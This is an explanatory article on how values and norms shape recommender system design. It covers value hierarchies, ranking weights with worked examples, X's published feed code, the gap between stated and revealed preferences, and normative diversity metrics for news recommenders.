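# Norms and values in recommender design: how they vary by content, place and time

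## Recommenders, values and norms: the basic notions

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a query. Recommenders fill social media feeds, news apps' front pages, music playlists and the rows of suggested products in online shops. Some match people with job openings or suggest health information. The collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, from which recommenders developed, predicted what one person would like from the recorded tastes of others, and most recommenders still look for patterns of that kind. Since nobody can look through everything on offer, a recommender's ordering largely determines what people see. Any ordering also favours some of the things people care about over others, such as a listener's immediate pleasure over an unknown musician's chance to find an audience.

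### From a pool of items to a feed

Companies publish little about how their recommenders work, but the large systems resemble one another. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give what they call a greatly simplified description of the common design. They draw partly on experience, since several of them worked on such systems at Meta, Google or Spotify.

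A recommender system begins with a pool of items. A news organisation may produce everything in its pool itself, a music service takes its pool from publishers, and on a social network anyone can post without prior review. Before the system recommends anything, moderators and automated filters remove items that break the platform's policies.

The remaining steps happen when a person opens the app. A fast, rough algorithm first cuts a pool of possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this person at that moment. Engineers tune this step to let too many items through, because later steps can discard poor candidates but can't recover good ones that were left out.

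Next the system predicts how likely the person is to react to each candidate, for example by clicking, sharing or staying on it for a while. It bases these predictions on the item's content, what the person has told the service, their past behaviour, and circumstances such as the time of day or the video now playing. It then combines the predictions with other signals, such as the credibility of the source, into a ranking score, typically a weighted sum. Choosing the weights involves much of the value judgement.

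The top-scoring items would already make a usable feed, but many systems re-rank them first. Each item has so far been scored separately, which misses qualities that only a set can have, such as variety. For example, ten excellent articles about the same football match make a poor front page. Re-ranking compares the items with each other and spreads out topics or sources.

Practitioners describe a system that ranks by predicted reactions as "optimising for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform, and that someone believes to correlate with value to the user, the platform or another party. That belief can be wrong. A person may watch a video to the end out of delight or disgust, and the log will look the same. This is one reason operators add signals other than engagement.

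Search is easy to confuse with recommendation. In search, a person types a query, and the results tend to be much less personalised than a feed. The query also shows what the person wants, whereas a recommender has to work from an aim that its designers supply. The boundary has become less clear since 2022. The Unified Search and Recommendation Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) says that large language models, among other techniques, have blurred the divide between systems driven by queries and systems driven by past interactions. There is still a question of who supplies the aim whenever software offers something that nobody asked for.

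Recommendation is also closely related to content removal. A moderator decides whether an item may appear at all, and a recommender orders the items that remain. The two overlap in practice because a platform can also demote an item, leaving it up but ranking it so low that few people see it. But removal alone cannot produce a feed, because after a platform has deleted every post that breaks its rules, it still has to choose which of the millions of permitted posts to put first.

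### Values and stakeholders

The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and others developed. Its practitioners consider human values throughout the design process. Their work has a conceptual part (which values are at stake, and whose), an empirical part (how a system affects the people who live with it) and a technical part (which features help or hinder a given value). In this tradition a value is "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and Stray and colleagues adopt that definition. Privacy, fairness, entertainment and being informed all count as values. The definition is deliberately wide, which lets Stray and colleagues group together concerns that separate research communities discuss as fairness, well-being, human rights or AI alignment (making AI systems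 act as their designers and users intend).

They also defend the focus on values against the objection that harm is the urgent matter. They reply that the difference is sometimes only one of wording, since a harm arises when a recommender works against something people value. Their more substantial reply is that a list of harms leaves out the good a recommender could do, and that engineers cannot build a system from prohibitions alone.

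A stakeholder is anyone whom a design choice affects. For a recommender, this includes the users, the people who make the items, the company that operates the system, and people who never use it, who are the easiest to forget. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) mentions driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, where a recommendation made to somebody else harms the residents.

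Which values a catalogue includes depends on who is consulted. The final text of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, published in June 2024 by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, lists some thirty values. The researchers merged four earlier compilations, then discussed the result with about 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all were based in the United States. The researchers had expected this and added material from elsewhere, including African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds among people. Drawing on more sources is not the same as asking people in Lagos or Jakarta what they want from a feed, and the paper does not present its catalogue as universal.

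### Value, norm and preference

Values are too broad to guide the design of a recommender on their own. Some of the more definite guidance comes from norms, which are shared standards of what should or should not be done in a given setting. A preference is what a person chooses or says they want, and it may differ from what that person values.

A person who considers it important to be well informed may still tap on celebrity gossip when she opens a news app, tired, at midnight. Being informed is her value, and gossip is her preference at that hour. The expectation in her society that news should not deceive its readers is a norm.

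Her preference, her value and the norm affect her feed in different ways. If the software follows her preference, it will show more gossip. Her value favours something else, perhaps a short account of the day's events, but it is too general to settle what that account should contain or whether she should see it at midnight. The norm forbids the app from presenting an invented story about a celebrity's death as news, however eagerly she would click on it, but does not require the app to withhold gossip or educate her. She could not waive the norm by enjoying the story, because other readers share the standard and would have grounds to object. The norm also depends on the setting, so the same story would be acceptable in a satire feed.

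Operators can observe preferences far more easily than values, because they see many clicks and few of users' reflections. Yet a person's preferences and values can differ for long periods of their life. The earlier paper by Stray and colleagues cites survey research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed in retrospect. Behaviour is weak evidence even of what a person wants. Stray and colleagues give reasons that include cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. For example, a reader who has only ever seen gossip in an app may click on it because she has stopped expecting anything better there.

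A preference that conflicts with a person's values can still be a real wish rather than a mistake, and people are entitled to gossip. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a user asks for dieting videos, the system can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos harm people with that condition. They leave open whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the request. Respect for her control over her own feed conflicts with concern for her health, and the definitions alone do not settle which should take priority.

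### What it means for norms to be a design input

A design input is something designers must settle before or while building a system, because the design depends on it. For example, the load a bridge must carry is a design input, whereas a hum in the wind that engineers notice only once the bridge is finished is an effect, which they may not be able to fix.

For much of the history of recommenders, designers have added norms after noticing problems. Early systems often ranked items by the likelihood of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the articles' substance. Once designers recognised the problem, they named it clickbait, looked for measures that were harder to game, such as the time a reader spends on a page, and later trained classifiers on examples labelled by people. Stray and colleagues repeatedly found that somebody notices a bad outcome, the company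 finds a way to detect it, and engineers then adjust the ranking. They call this practice "fundamentally reactive".

They object partly to the delay, since each round of research, labelling and training takes months if not years, and a problem is often widespread before the round begins. They also object to side effects. A company that moves from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app may get less clickbait but more compulsive use, which is harder to measure. The procedure also depends on someone noticing the problem. Problems that designers and their friends run into get attention first, and designers use their own moral views to decide what counts as a problem. The evidence is a set of case studies of large companies, many of them known from the companies' own announcements, so it shows that the pattern recurs but not how common it is.

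A more basic reason for treating norms as an input is that ranking software needs an objective. "Do not promote false information" is a sound rule for a news recommender, but it doesn't help it choose among the thousands of true articles published that day. Stray and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good. Giving people whatever they choose is also an objective, even if it seems neutral. It puts what readers want in the moment above what they value on reflection, and puts readers above everyone else with a stake in the matter. A designer who adopts it has therefore chosen whose interests and which values come first, perhaps without noticing.

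Designers cannot settle everything in advance, because some effects of a recommender appear only when millions of people use it. But they can state beforehand what the system is for, whose interests count, and which standards it must not breach. They can then check the effects they discover later against these statements.

### How the discussion took shape

The two papers by Jonathan Stray and co-authors mark a change of emphasis among people who build recommenders. The 2021 paper described how companies had altered their systems to serve particular values, and proposed borrowing methods from research on AI alignment. The longer synthesis, which circulated from 2022 and reached a journal in 2024, covered measurement, product design and policy as well. It is practical and starts after an organisation has chosen a value to promote. Stray and colleagues list how to choose values, taking all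 stakeholders into account, as a major open problem.

A series of workshops called NORMalize took up that earlier stage. It began in September 2023 in Singapore at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems, whose audience is mostly technical. Vrijenhoek, Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *NORMalize*, asked participants to practise "normative thinking", or reasoning about what a system should be rather than what it currently is. In the morning exercise, each group took a real service such as YouTube or Spotify, listed its stakeholders, and divided one hundred points among the competing values. Each member spoke for one stakeholder, and because the points were limited, the group had to set priorities among the values. The organisers gave everyday examples in NORMalize's *The First Workshop on the Normative Design and Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), such as whether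 a recipe recommender should favour healthy dishes or dishes made from local and fresh ingredients.

The second NORMalize workshop took place in Bari in October 2024. *Report on NORMalize* (Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2024) records six accepted papers and a set of deliberately provocative statements for the audience to dispute. One was that nobody needs personalised recommenders. Participants held that some news should reach everyone, so editors should keep control of part of a news site, but that personalisation can bring up regional stories that would never make the homepage. Whether to personalise at all is therefore one of the decisions to make before building a recommender. Another statement was that NORMalize should skip a year so that related workshops could grow, which participants argued against.

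The NORMalize workshop returned in Prague in September 2025 with different submission criteria. Scholars in law, the social sciences and the humanities publish mainly in journals that recommender engineers seldom read, so Michiels, Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2025), in *NORMalize 2025*, invited already published work as well as early research ideas. Six of the ten talks on the programme (NORMalize, 2025) presented published work, including a legal argument about recommenders and the public interest under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

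There seems to have been no fourth edition in 2026. The conference's official list, ACM RecSys' *Workshops* (2026), does not include one. Other workshops on that list included related subjects, notably BEYOND (2026), whose organisers called for papers on value-sensitive design and on conflicts between values.

The 2025 organisers also stated a principle that the earlier editions had left implicit. Michiels and colleagues write that normative thinking helps people work out a claim about one system, given its goals and environment, but does not lead to general design standards for recommenders. Norms can vary with at least three aspects of that environment. They vary with content, so people hold a news feed to different standards than a playlist or a list of job openings. They vary with place, because societies differ in what they permit, prize and find offensive. They also vary with time,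 since people may revise a norm after engineers have built it into a ranking rule.

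## From a value to a ranking rule

Ranking software works with numbers, so it cannot directly use a value such as being informed. Specification translates a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that engineers can measure and build. This process is usually represented as a values hierarchy, which Van de Poel (2024) describes in *Design for values*. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle that state what respecting a value means in a particular context, and design requirements at the bottom.

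Clickbait shows how the levels connect in a news feed. The value is being informed. One norm that serves it is that a headline should not mislead readers about the article. The requirement might be that the feed place misleading headlines below comparable honest ones. To act on this, a recommender needs a metric, such as the probability that a post is clickbait, which a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories) can estimate. It also needs a weight, such as −10, which multiplies that probability in the ranking score.

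### Decisions on the way down

Each step down requires a decision that the level above leaves open, starting with what the value means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and applies each to the design of a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, the app needs screens where users decide who receives their data and can later change their minds. In the third conception, information should flow only where people find it appropriate, so a doctor may see a medical record but an employer may not. Designers using this conception have to establish such norms beforehand and build them into the app.

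Diversity in a feed is just as open to interpretation. Stray and colleagues observe that in studies of recommenders it typically means a mix of political left and right, or the presence of marginalised communities. It could equally mean a mix of topics or cultures.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, stress that the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones. In their example, stakeholders take privacy to require informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure, and engineers implement consent as an opt-in that needs explicit permission. In another setting the same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant. The levels are linked because people want the lower one for the sake of the higher one, whether as a means to the value, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that enables it, or the removal of an obstacle. The clickbait penalty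 removes an obstacle, but a feed without clickbait could still leave its readers ignorant, so a designer who wants informed readers has more to specify.

The hierarchy also works from the bottom up. An engineer who inherits a large weight on comments can ask what the weight is for. It might be meant to encourage lively conversation or to increase time in the app, and each purpose calls for a different correction when the comments turn nasty.

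Choosing a metric narrows a value further. Stray and colleagues report that Spotify has defined a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check that, but a musician might mean something else by fairness, such as how much artists earn. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) turns principles that guide public service media into a mathematical measure and tests it alongside other metrics. The researchers acknowledge that concepts from an earlier media age are hard to apply to digital platforms.

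### Identification, operationalisation, adjustment

Companies have rarely started from the top of the hierarchy. Stray and colleagues (2021) divide the usual reactive practice into three steps.

The first is identification, in which designers notice a bad outcome and define a concept for it, such as clickbait.

The next step is operationalisation, which means developing a procedure for finding instances of the concept. For clickbait, early measures included reading time and, at Facebook, a comparison of how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, trained classifiers worked better than such measures alone, which Stray and colleagues attribute to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

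The last step is adjustment, which engineers can make at three points. During training, they can include reducing the prevalence of clickbait among the model's objectives. When choosing which new versions to launch, they can favour those that lower it. While the system is serving a feed, they can demote or remove individual items.

Most people agree on what clickbait is and dislike it, which makes it an easy case. Twitter's attempt to promote "healthy conversation" was harder. One prototype broke the idea down into shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity, and its builders trained models on human labels for these. In practice, "healthy" then meant whatever the labellers had marked and the models had learned to imitate. Such models also make mistakes, and Stray and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers for toxic comments can misjudge remarks in ways biased by race and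 gender.

### Where encoded values sit

An encoded value is a value as implemented in a system. A system can encode values in seven places, and a single concern, such as clickbait, may appear in all of them.

| Place | What people decide there | The clickbait case |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Which items may enter the ranking | Whether to exclude a site that publishes little else |
| Rater guidelines | How human raters should judge an item | Whether a teasing but accurate headline counts |
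| Labelled data | Which examples, and whose labels, a classifier learns from | Which languages and publishers to include |
| Classifiers | Which errors are tolerable | How many honest headlines to demote by mistake |
| Score weights | How much each prediction counts | The size of the penalty |
| Launch metrics | What a new version must improve | Whether to launch a version that raises both time in the app and clickbait |
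| Written instructions to a language model | How the model should judge or order items | What the instruction means by "misleading" |

The entries can conflict, as when a team writes careful rater guidelines but then launches whichever version keeps people in the app longest. They also differ in how easily an outsider can find them. A written instruction is easy to read, although its effect depends on how the model interprets it. A classifier's tolerance for error is harder to find, because it may be a single threshold in a configuration file.

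X, formerly Twitter, offers a rare look at such choices because it has published code for its main feed. It released a version in January 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and has since published a major update. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the updated code with the help of AI, describes two sets of rules for whether a post may appear. Posts from accounts that the user follows skip 26 of the checks that strangers' posts must pass. Some of these checks use classifiers that catch as much spam as possible but raise more false alarms as a result. The eligibility rules thus reflect a judgement about what users are owed, since hiding a stranger's harmless post does the user little harm, while hiding a friend's withholds something she asked for.

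### One weight and three posts

Weights are the easiest place to watch a value at work. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, call the scoring formula a "value model" and illustrate it with a weighted sum. As Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces it, the formula gives a predicted like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and subtracts 10 times the probability of clickbait. It also has terms for viewing time, fake accounts and low-quality news, which the following invented example leaves out. The weight on comments is left open as *w*:

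Score = 1 × P(like) + *w* × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose that three posts compete for the top of one person's feed.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | P(clickbait) | Score, *w* = 3 | Score, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative post | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Friend's photo | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| News explainer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

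With *w* = 3, the provocative post scores 0.10 + 0.90 + 1.00 − 0.50 = 1.50 and comes first, and the news explainer comes last. With *w* = 1, the order reverses, and at *w* = 1.5 all three posts tie at 1.05.

The model's predictions about this person, and therefore its accuracy, are the same in both columns. Only *w* differs, and it reflects an opinion about how much a comment is worth next to a like. Someone who sees comments as conversation has a reason to set *w* at 3, while someone who sees them mostly as quarrels has a reason to prefer 1.

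A designer who dislikes the first order could also leave *w* at 3 and double the clickbait penalty to 20. The scores would then be 1.00, 1.35 and 1.10, with the friend's photo on top and the provocative post at the bottom. Lowering *w* and raising the penalty both demote the provocative post, but for different reasons, so they will affect later posts differently. A lower weight on comments would reduce the score of a sincere post that starts a long argument, while a higher clickbait penalty would not.

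Real weights are harder to read as statements of value, because they also correct for how people use buttons. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if a platform enlarges its like button, people press it more often and a like means less, so engineers may adjust its weight. X's weights show a similar correction. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists weights for about sixty predicted reactions, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to the moderators. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so the widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. A 60 per cent chance of a like adds 0.30 to a post's score, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report it subtracts 0.234. Reports are so rare that a small weight would leave them with no influence.

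Other numbers in the code look more like preferences for one kind of feed. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent. But the weights alone don't show which posts will appear in a feed. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* objected that X released only part of its code, without details of the training data or the final model. Outsiders can't tell from a weight of −234, for example, which posts the model expects people to report.

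### Why no ranking is value-free

The invented example suggests a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. There are more eligible items than anyone can look at, so some must come before others.
2. Items that come first get more attention, and this matters to readers, to the people who made the items and sometimes to third parties.
3. Facts about the items and predictions about users do not produce an order until somebody decides what counts in an item's favour, and how much.
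4. More than one such decision is always possible, and different decisions serve different interests or values.
5. Therefore any ranking favours some values over others, whether or not its designers meant it to.

Experimental evidence supports the claim about attention. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists on a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that took an early lead became more visible and extended that lead. The hits varied widely between identical set-ups, and popularity was poorly predicted by quality as measured in a control group.

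Even an ordering that seems to require no decision about what counts has to be chosen by someone who thinks it better than the alternatives, or at least doesn't care about the difference. Newest-first, the usual example, rewards people who post often and when others are awake, and it can bury a careful article under a hundred quick remarks. A random order treats items equally, in a strong sense, by giving each the same chance, but it wastes readers' time. Either may be the right choice for some service.

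Letting an algorithm set the weights doesn't avoid the decision either. Some companies tune them automatically to raise one overriding metric, such as retention, according to Thorburn and colleagues. The judgement then lies in choosing that metric. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a more careful method, tested on millions of Twitter users, that treats value to the user as a hidden quantity and infers it statistically from many engagement signals. For at least one signal, a person has to establish beforehand how likely the user is to value an item given that signal. The method can estimate the rest from data.

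The conclusion rules out only a ranking that is neutral in every respect at once. A ranking can still be neutral in a particular respect, for instance between two political parties, so a company that calls its feed neutral has to say what it is neutral between. The conclusion does not imply that all rankings are equally partisan or that engineers secretly intended every effect.

### Giving people what they want

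An operator might accept the argument and still hope to keep its own values out of the feed by giving people what they want. This would respect users' choices and keep engineers from imposing their tastes, but "want" is ambiguous because what people choose can differ from what they value. Brown uses an older philosophical distinction between first-order desires, which arise without reflection, and second-order desires, which are about what to desire. A person can want to keep scrolling and also want to be free of that desire, but a log of her behaviour records only the scrolling.

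Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with in a feed with what they say they want from one. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but they had not engaged more with high-quality sources in the mock feed.

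Twenty participants went on to an interview. Each chose one of three imaginary users, such as a young conservative, and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled this engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put more trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment.

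The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who had none. They wanted to know how people make sense of the gap. Their test for a gap was also generous, since it counted anyone who engaged with low-quality news after giving that type one coin or less, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. People may also be more high-minded about a feed they design for somebody else than about their own, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

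Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement-driven one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about keeping people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. They picked posts that grabbed attention instead, so even their considered choices were a poor guide to what they valued.

The study still raises a problem for the objection. The same people chose one feed with their clicks and another with their coins, so "give people what they want" does not settle which to build. Kim and colleagues favour the stated preference because people had time to reflect, though they grant that true preferences may be impossible to ascertain. This is a defensible judgement about which part of a person should count.

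The objector's best reply is to let users decide, through sliders or re-ranking tools they can steer. This shifts some of the choice to users, but somebody still sets the default and picks the sliders. Kim and colleagues warn that a fixed set of sliders could nudge users toward the designers' idea of a good feed. Other people also have a stake in the ranking. A musician, for example, has an interest in being heard that is not among the listener's wants. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) argues that an evaluation should start from the values that each stakeholder pursues.

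### How far people agree on the values in a post

If behaviour is a poor guide to values, an operator might try to measure values in the content itself, and rank posts higher if they express, say, tolerance. Language models make this feasible at scale. This approach requires people to agree, at least roughly, on which values a post expresses.

In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on X. They collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users, chosen to resemble the national population, and selected posts likely to express a range of values. A separate group of 1,079 Americans then rated 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Raters scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 basic values. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for values that all societies would recognise, and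 includes humility, tradition, achievement and personal security. Raters first had to complete a training exercise and pass a test.

The raters still agreed little. When two people ranked the 19 values in the same post, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.201, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. All the raters agreed that the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers.

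| Comparison with an individual's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues explain that these figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change in one rating can move that value past many others in the order. If one rater sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree on 17 of 19 values, but their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any values, their perfect agreement is left out of the calculation. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers. On the original scale, an individual's rating differed from the others' average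 by about 1.1 points out of 6. The difference was largest for humility and caring, at about 1.6, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4.

Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Using each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised the personalised model's agreement with that rater from 0.294 to 0.334. This modest gain suggests that people differ in stable ways and are not merely careless, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

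A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might match the average rater better, but the main difficulty would remain because no single label can agree with two people who disagree. A classifier trained on averaged labels reproduces the average rater's reading of a post, in this case that of an American looking at posts on X. The ranking score then multiplies that reading by a weight as if the reading were a measured property of the post. Whoever builds the classifier has to decide whose reading counts, as well as which values to promote.

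A post can also express a value without serving it. A post that praises honesty may be false, and a reader who cares about tradition may gain nothing from a stream of posts that celebrate it.

Adjusting the classifier to each reader suits a reader who wants more posts that express caring, because her own sense of caring is the relevant one. It suits a norm against humiliating people less well, because that norm also protects the person in the post. If each reader's calibration answers settled what counts as humiliation, the same post could break the rule in one feed but not in another, and its target would have no common standard to appeal to.

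## How the right norms depend on the kind of content

The same ranking rule can be acceptable for one kind of content and wrong for another. A shop may list its best-selling kettle first, but a medical site that ranked treatments by sales would alarm people.

### The argument from purpose

The usual explanation is that different kinds of content have different purposes. This supports an argument for setting norms domain by domain:

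1. Each content domain distributes a good that people want for some purpose. News tells them about public affairs, for instance, and job openings lead them to work.
2. That purpose justifies the domain's norms about who should get what.
3. A recommender in the domain does part of the distributing.
4. So the recommender should follow the domain's norms.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended the first two premises in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that no single principle can settle how to distribute everything a society has, because the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should go to the sick and public offices to qualified candidates, while hats can go to anyone who can pay for them. Injustice often occurs, he thought, when people use a good from one sphere to gain control in another, as when rich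 people buy the favour of judges.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, reasoned similarly about information. Her theory of contextual integrity is the source of the idea, mentioned earlier for health apps, that privacy means appropriate flow. Whether a flow fits the norms of its setting depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but they can be bad, so a new practice can override them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A job site therefore can't justify showing engineering jobs mainly to men by pointing out that employers have always hired that way.

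Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write about AI systems in general, but their *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports the step from the third premise to the conclusion. They reject the common aim of satisfying people's preferences, partly because preferences change and conflict across contexts. In their view, a system with a narrow job should meet standards specific to its task, context or role, and everyone with a stake should help to negotiate those standards. They also warn against confusing a judgement that something meets a norm with an overall preference for it. A reader may consider an article accurate and still not want to read it. A recommender trained only on what she wants to read has no record of whether she considers an article accurate, which is the judgement that matters most in news.

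Because a recommender chooses what to show people, its operator takes on some duties of the domain, but only those that concern what people get to see. A postman also distributes newspapers, but he isn't expected to balance their politics because he doesn't choose what to deliver. For example, an employer has to judge which applicant would do a job best, while a job site distributes only the chance to hear about the job, so its operator's duty is to avoid hiding the opening from people who could do the job.

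When the Partnership on AI surveyed about 40 experts on the catalogue of values by Stray and colleagues, it assumed that a value's importance depends on the type of recommender. The experts first chose a type, such as social media or a news aggregator, and then rated how important each value was for that type rather than in general. With so few people spread over several types, the ratings would be weak evidence of how the types differ.

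### What diversity means in the news

News is a good test of the argument because researchers have worked out in detail what its purpose requires. Much of their work concerns diversity. In most recommender research, a list is diverse if its items differ from each other. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, give the example of a search for "orange", which should return the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia. Measures of this kind suit music, films and online dating. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) classes them as descriptive, in contrast to normative measures, which relate a feed to ethical and democratic responsibilities. By a descriptive measure, ten articles on ten topics are diverse even if they all quote only the government.

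What normative diversity requires depends on what citizens need from the news. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, the legal scholar Helberger (2019) approaches this through theories of democracy. She examines three models in detail (liberal, participatory and deliberative) and briefly discusses a fourth, the critical model. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues turned all four into design criteria.

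On the liberal model, citizens know best what they need and have few democratic duties beyond casting an informed vote. If a reader supports fishing quotas and opens her news app only for articles about them, a liberal recommender would help her specialise. Helberger even suggests that a filter bubble, a feed that shows people only what they already like, could become an "expertise bubble" that makes knowledgeable citizens more knowledgeable. The reader would still need to hear about crises and, before an election, about the parties' programmes, but she could find this news elsewhere on the website.

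In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in public life, so they need to follow it. Our reader would see the same main topics as everyone else, in articles suited to her reading level, with the main opinions represented in proportion to their place in society. The deliberative model puts reasoned argument first. Under it, the app would show her calm arguments against quotas and give them as much space as the arguments in favour. Personalisation is useful here because the app needs data on her views to select articles that challenge them. Under the critical model, the feed should feature people the news usually leaves out, perhaps the migrant deckhands on the trawlers, and it need not soften their anger.

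In *RADio*, the extended version of their work on metrics, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) remark that most current recommenders follow the liberal model inadvertently. As Helberger describes it, however, the model requires more than ranking by clicks. She accepts cat videos and celebrity news if they result from readers' free choice, but regards a feed as suspect when readers can neither understand nor influence the selection. She also requires independence from advertisers and political parties. A feed that maximises clicks and offers no controls would not meet these conditions.

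### Measuring the models

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) provides five metrics that a newsroom can use to check a feed against one of these models. Each compares the make-up of a recommended list with that of another set of articles, such as the reader's history or everything available that day.

| Metric | What it compares | What the models call for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and reading difficulty in the list and in the reader's history | Liberal: a close match on both. Participatory: a close match on difficulty only |
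| Fragmentation | News events in the lists of two readers | Liberal: large differences. Participatory and deliberative: small ones |
| Activation | Emotional intensity of the list and of the available articles | Deliberative: low. Participatory: medium. Critical: high |
| Representation | Political viewpoints in the list and in the available articles | Participatory: proportional shares. Deliberative: equal shares. Critical: larger shares for rarer views |
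| Alternative voices | Minority and majority speakers in the list and in the available articles | Participatory: medium divergence. Critical: high |

Readers pay less attention to items further down a list, so the metrics give each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank. Suppose a list has one article featuring the opposition and three featuring the government, and the editors want the two sides to have equal shares. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to about 2.08. The opposition's share is 48 per cent (1/2.08) if its article comes first and 12 per cent (0.25/2.08) if it comes last. An unweighted count would give 25 per cent in both cases.

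The metrics then measure how far these shares are from the target, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the target, *Q* the weighted list and *M* the average of the two, the formula is

JS = H(*M*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. With two categories and base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when one category has everything, to 1, when the shares are equal.

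With the opposition first, *Q* is 48:52 and *M* is 49:51, so JS = 0.9997 − 0.5000 − 0.4994 = 0.0003. With the opposition last, *Q* is 12:88 and *M* is 31:69, so JS = 0.893 − 0.500 − 0.265 = 0.128. Vrijenhoek and colleagues take the square root because it behaves like a proper distance. This gives 0.017 and 0.358, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The target matters as much as the order. Suppose the opposition appears in a quarter of the articles available that day. A participatory newsroom would want the list to reflect that share, so the same four lists receive quite different scores.

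| Rank of the opposition's article | Its weighted share | Distance from equal shares | Distance from a one-quarter share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.017 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.313 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.358 | 0.143 |

A deliberative newsroom should put the article first and a participatory one should put it second. Neither has made a mistake about the data.

The weights are optional. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) turns them off because it concerns the choice of candidates, before any ranking. Without them, every order in the four-article case would score 0.221 against equal shares. The same paper notes that no score is good or bad in itself. *D-RDW* (2025) therefore ranks its results against target values derived from the norms its researchers chose, rather than against the highest possible score.

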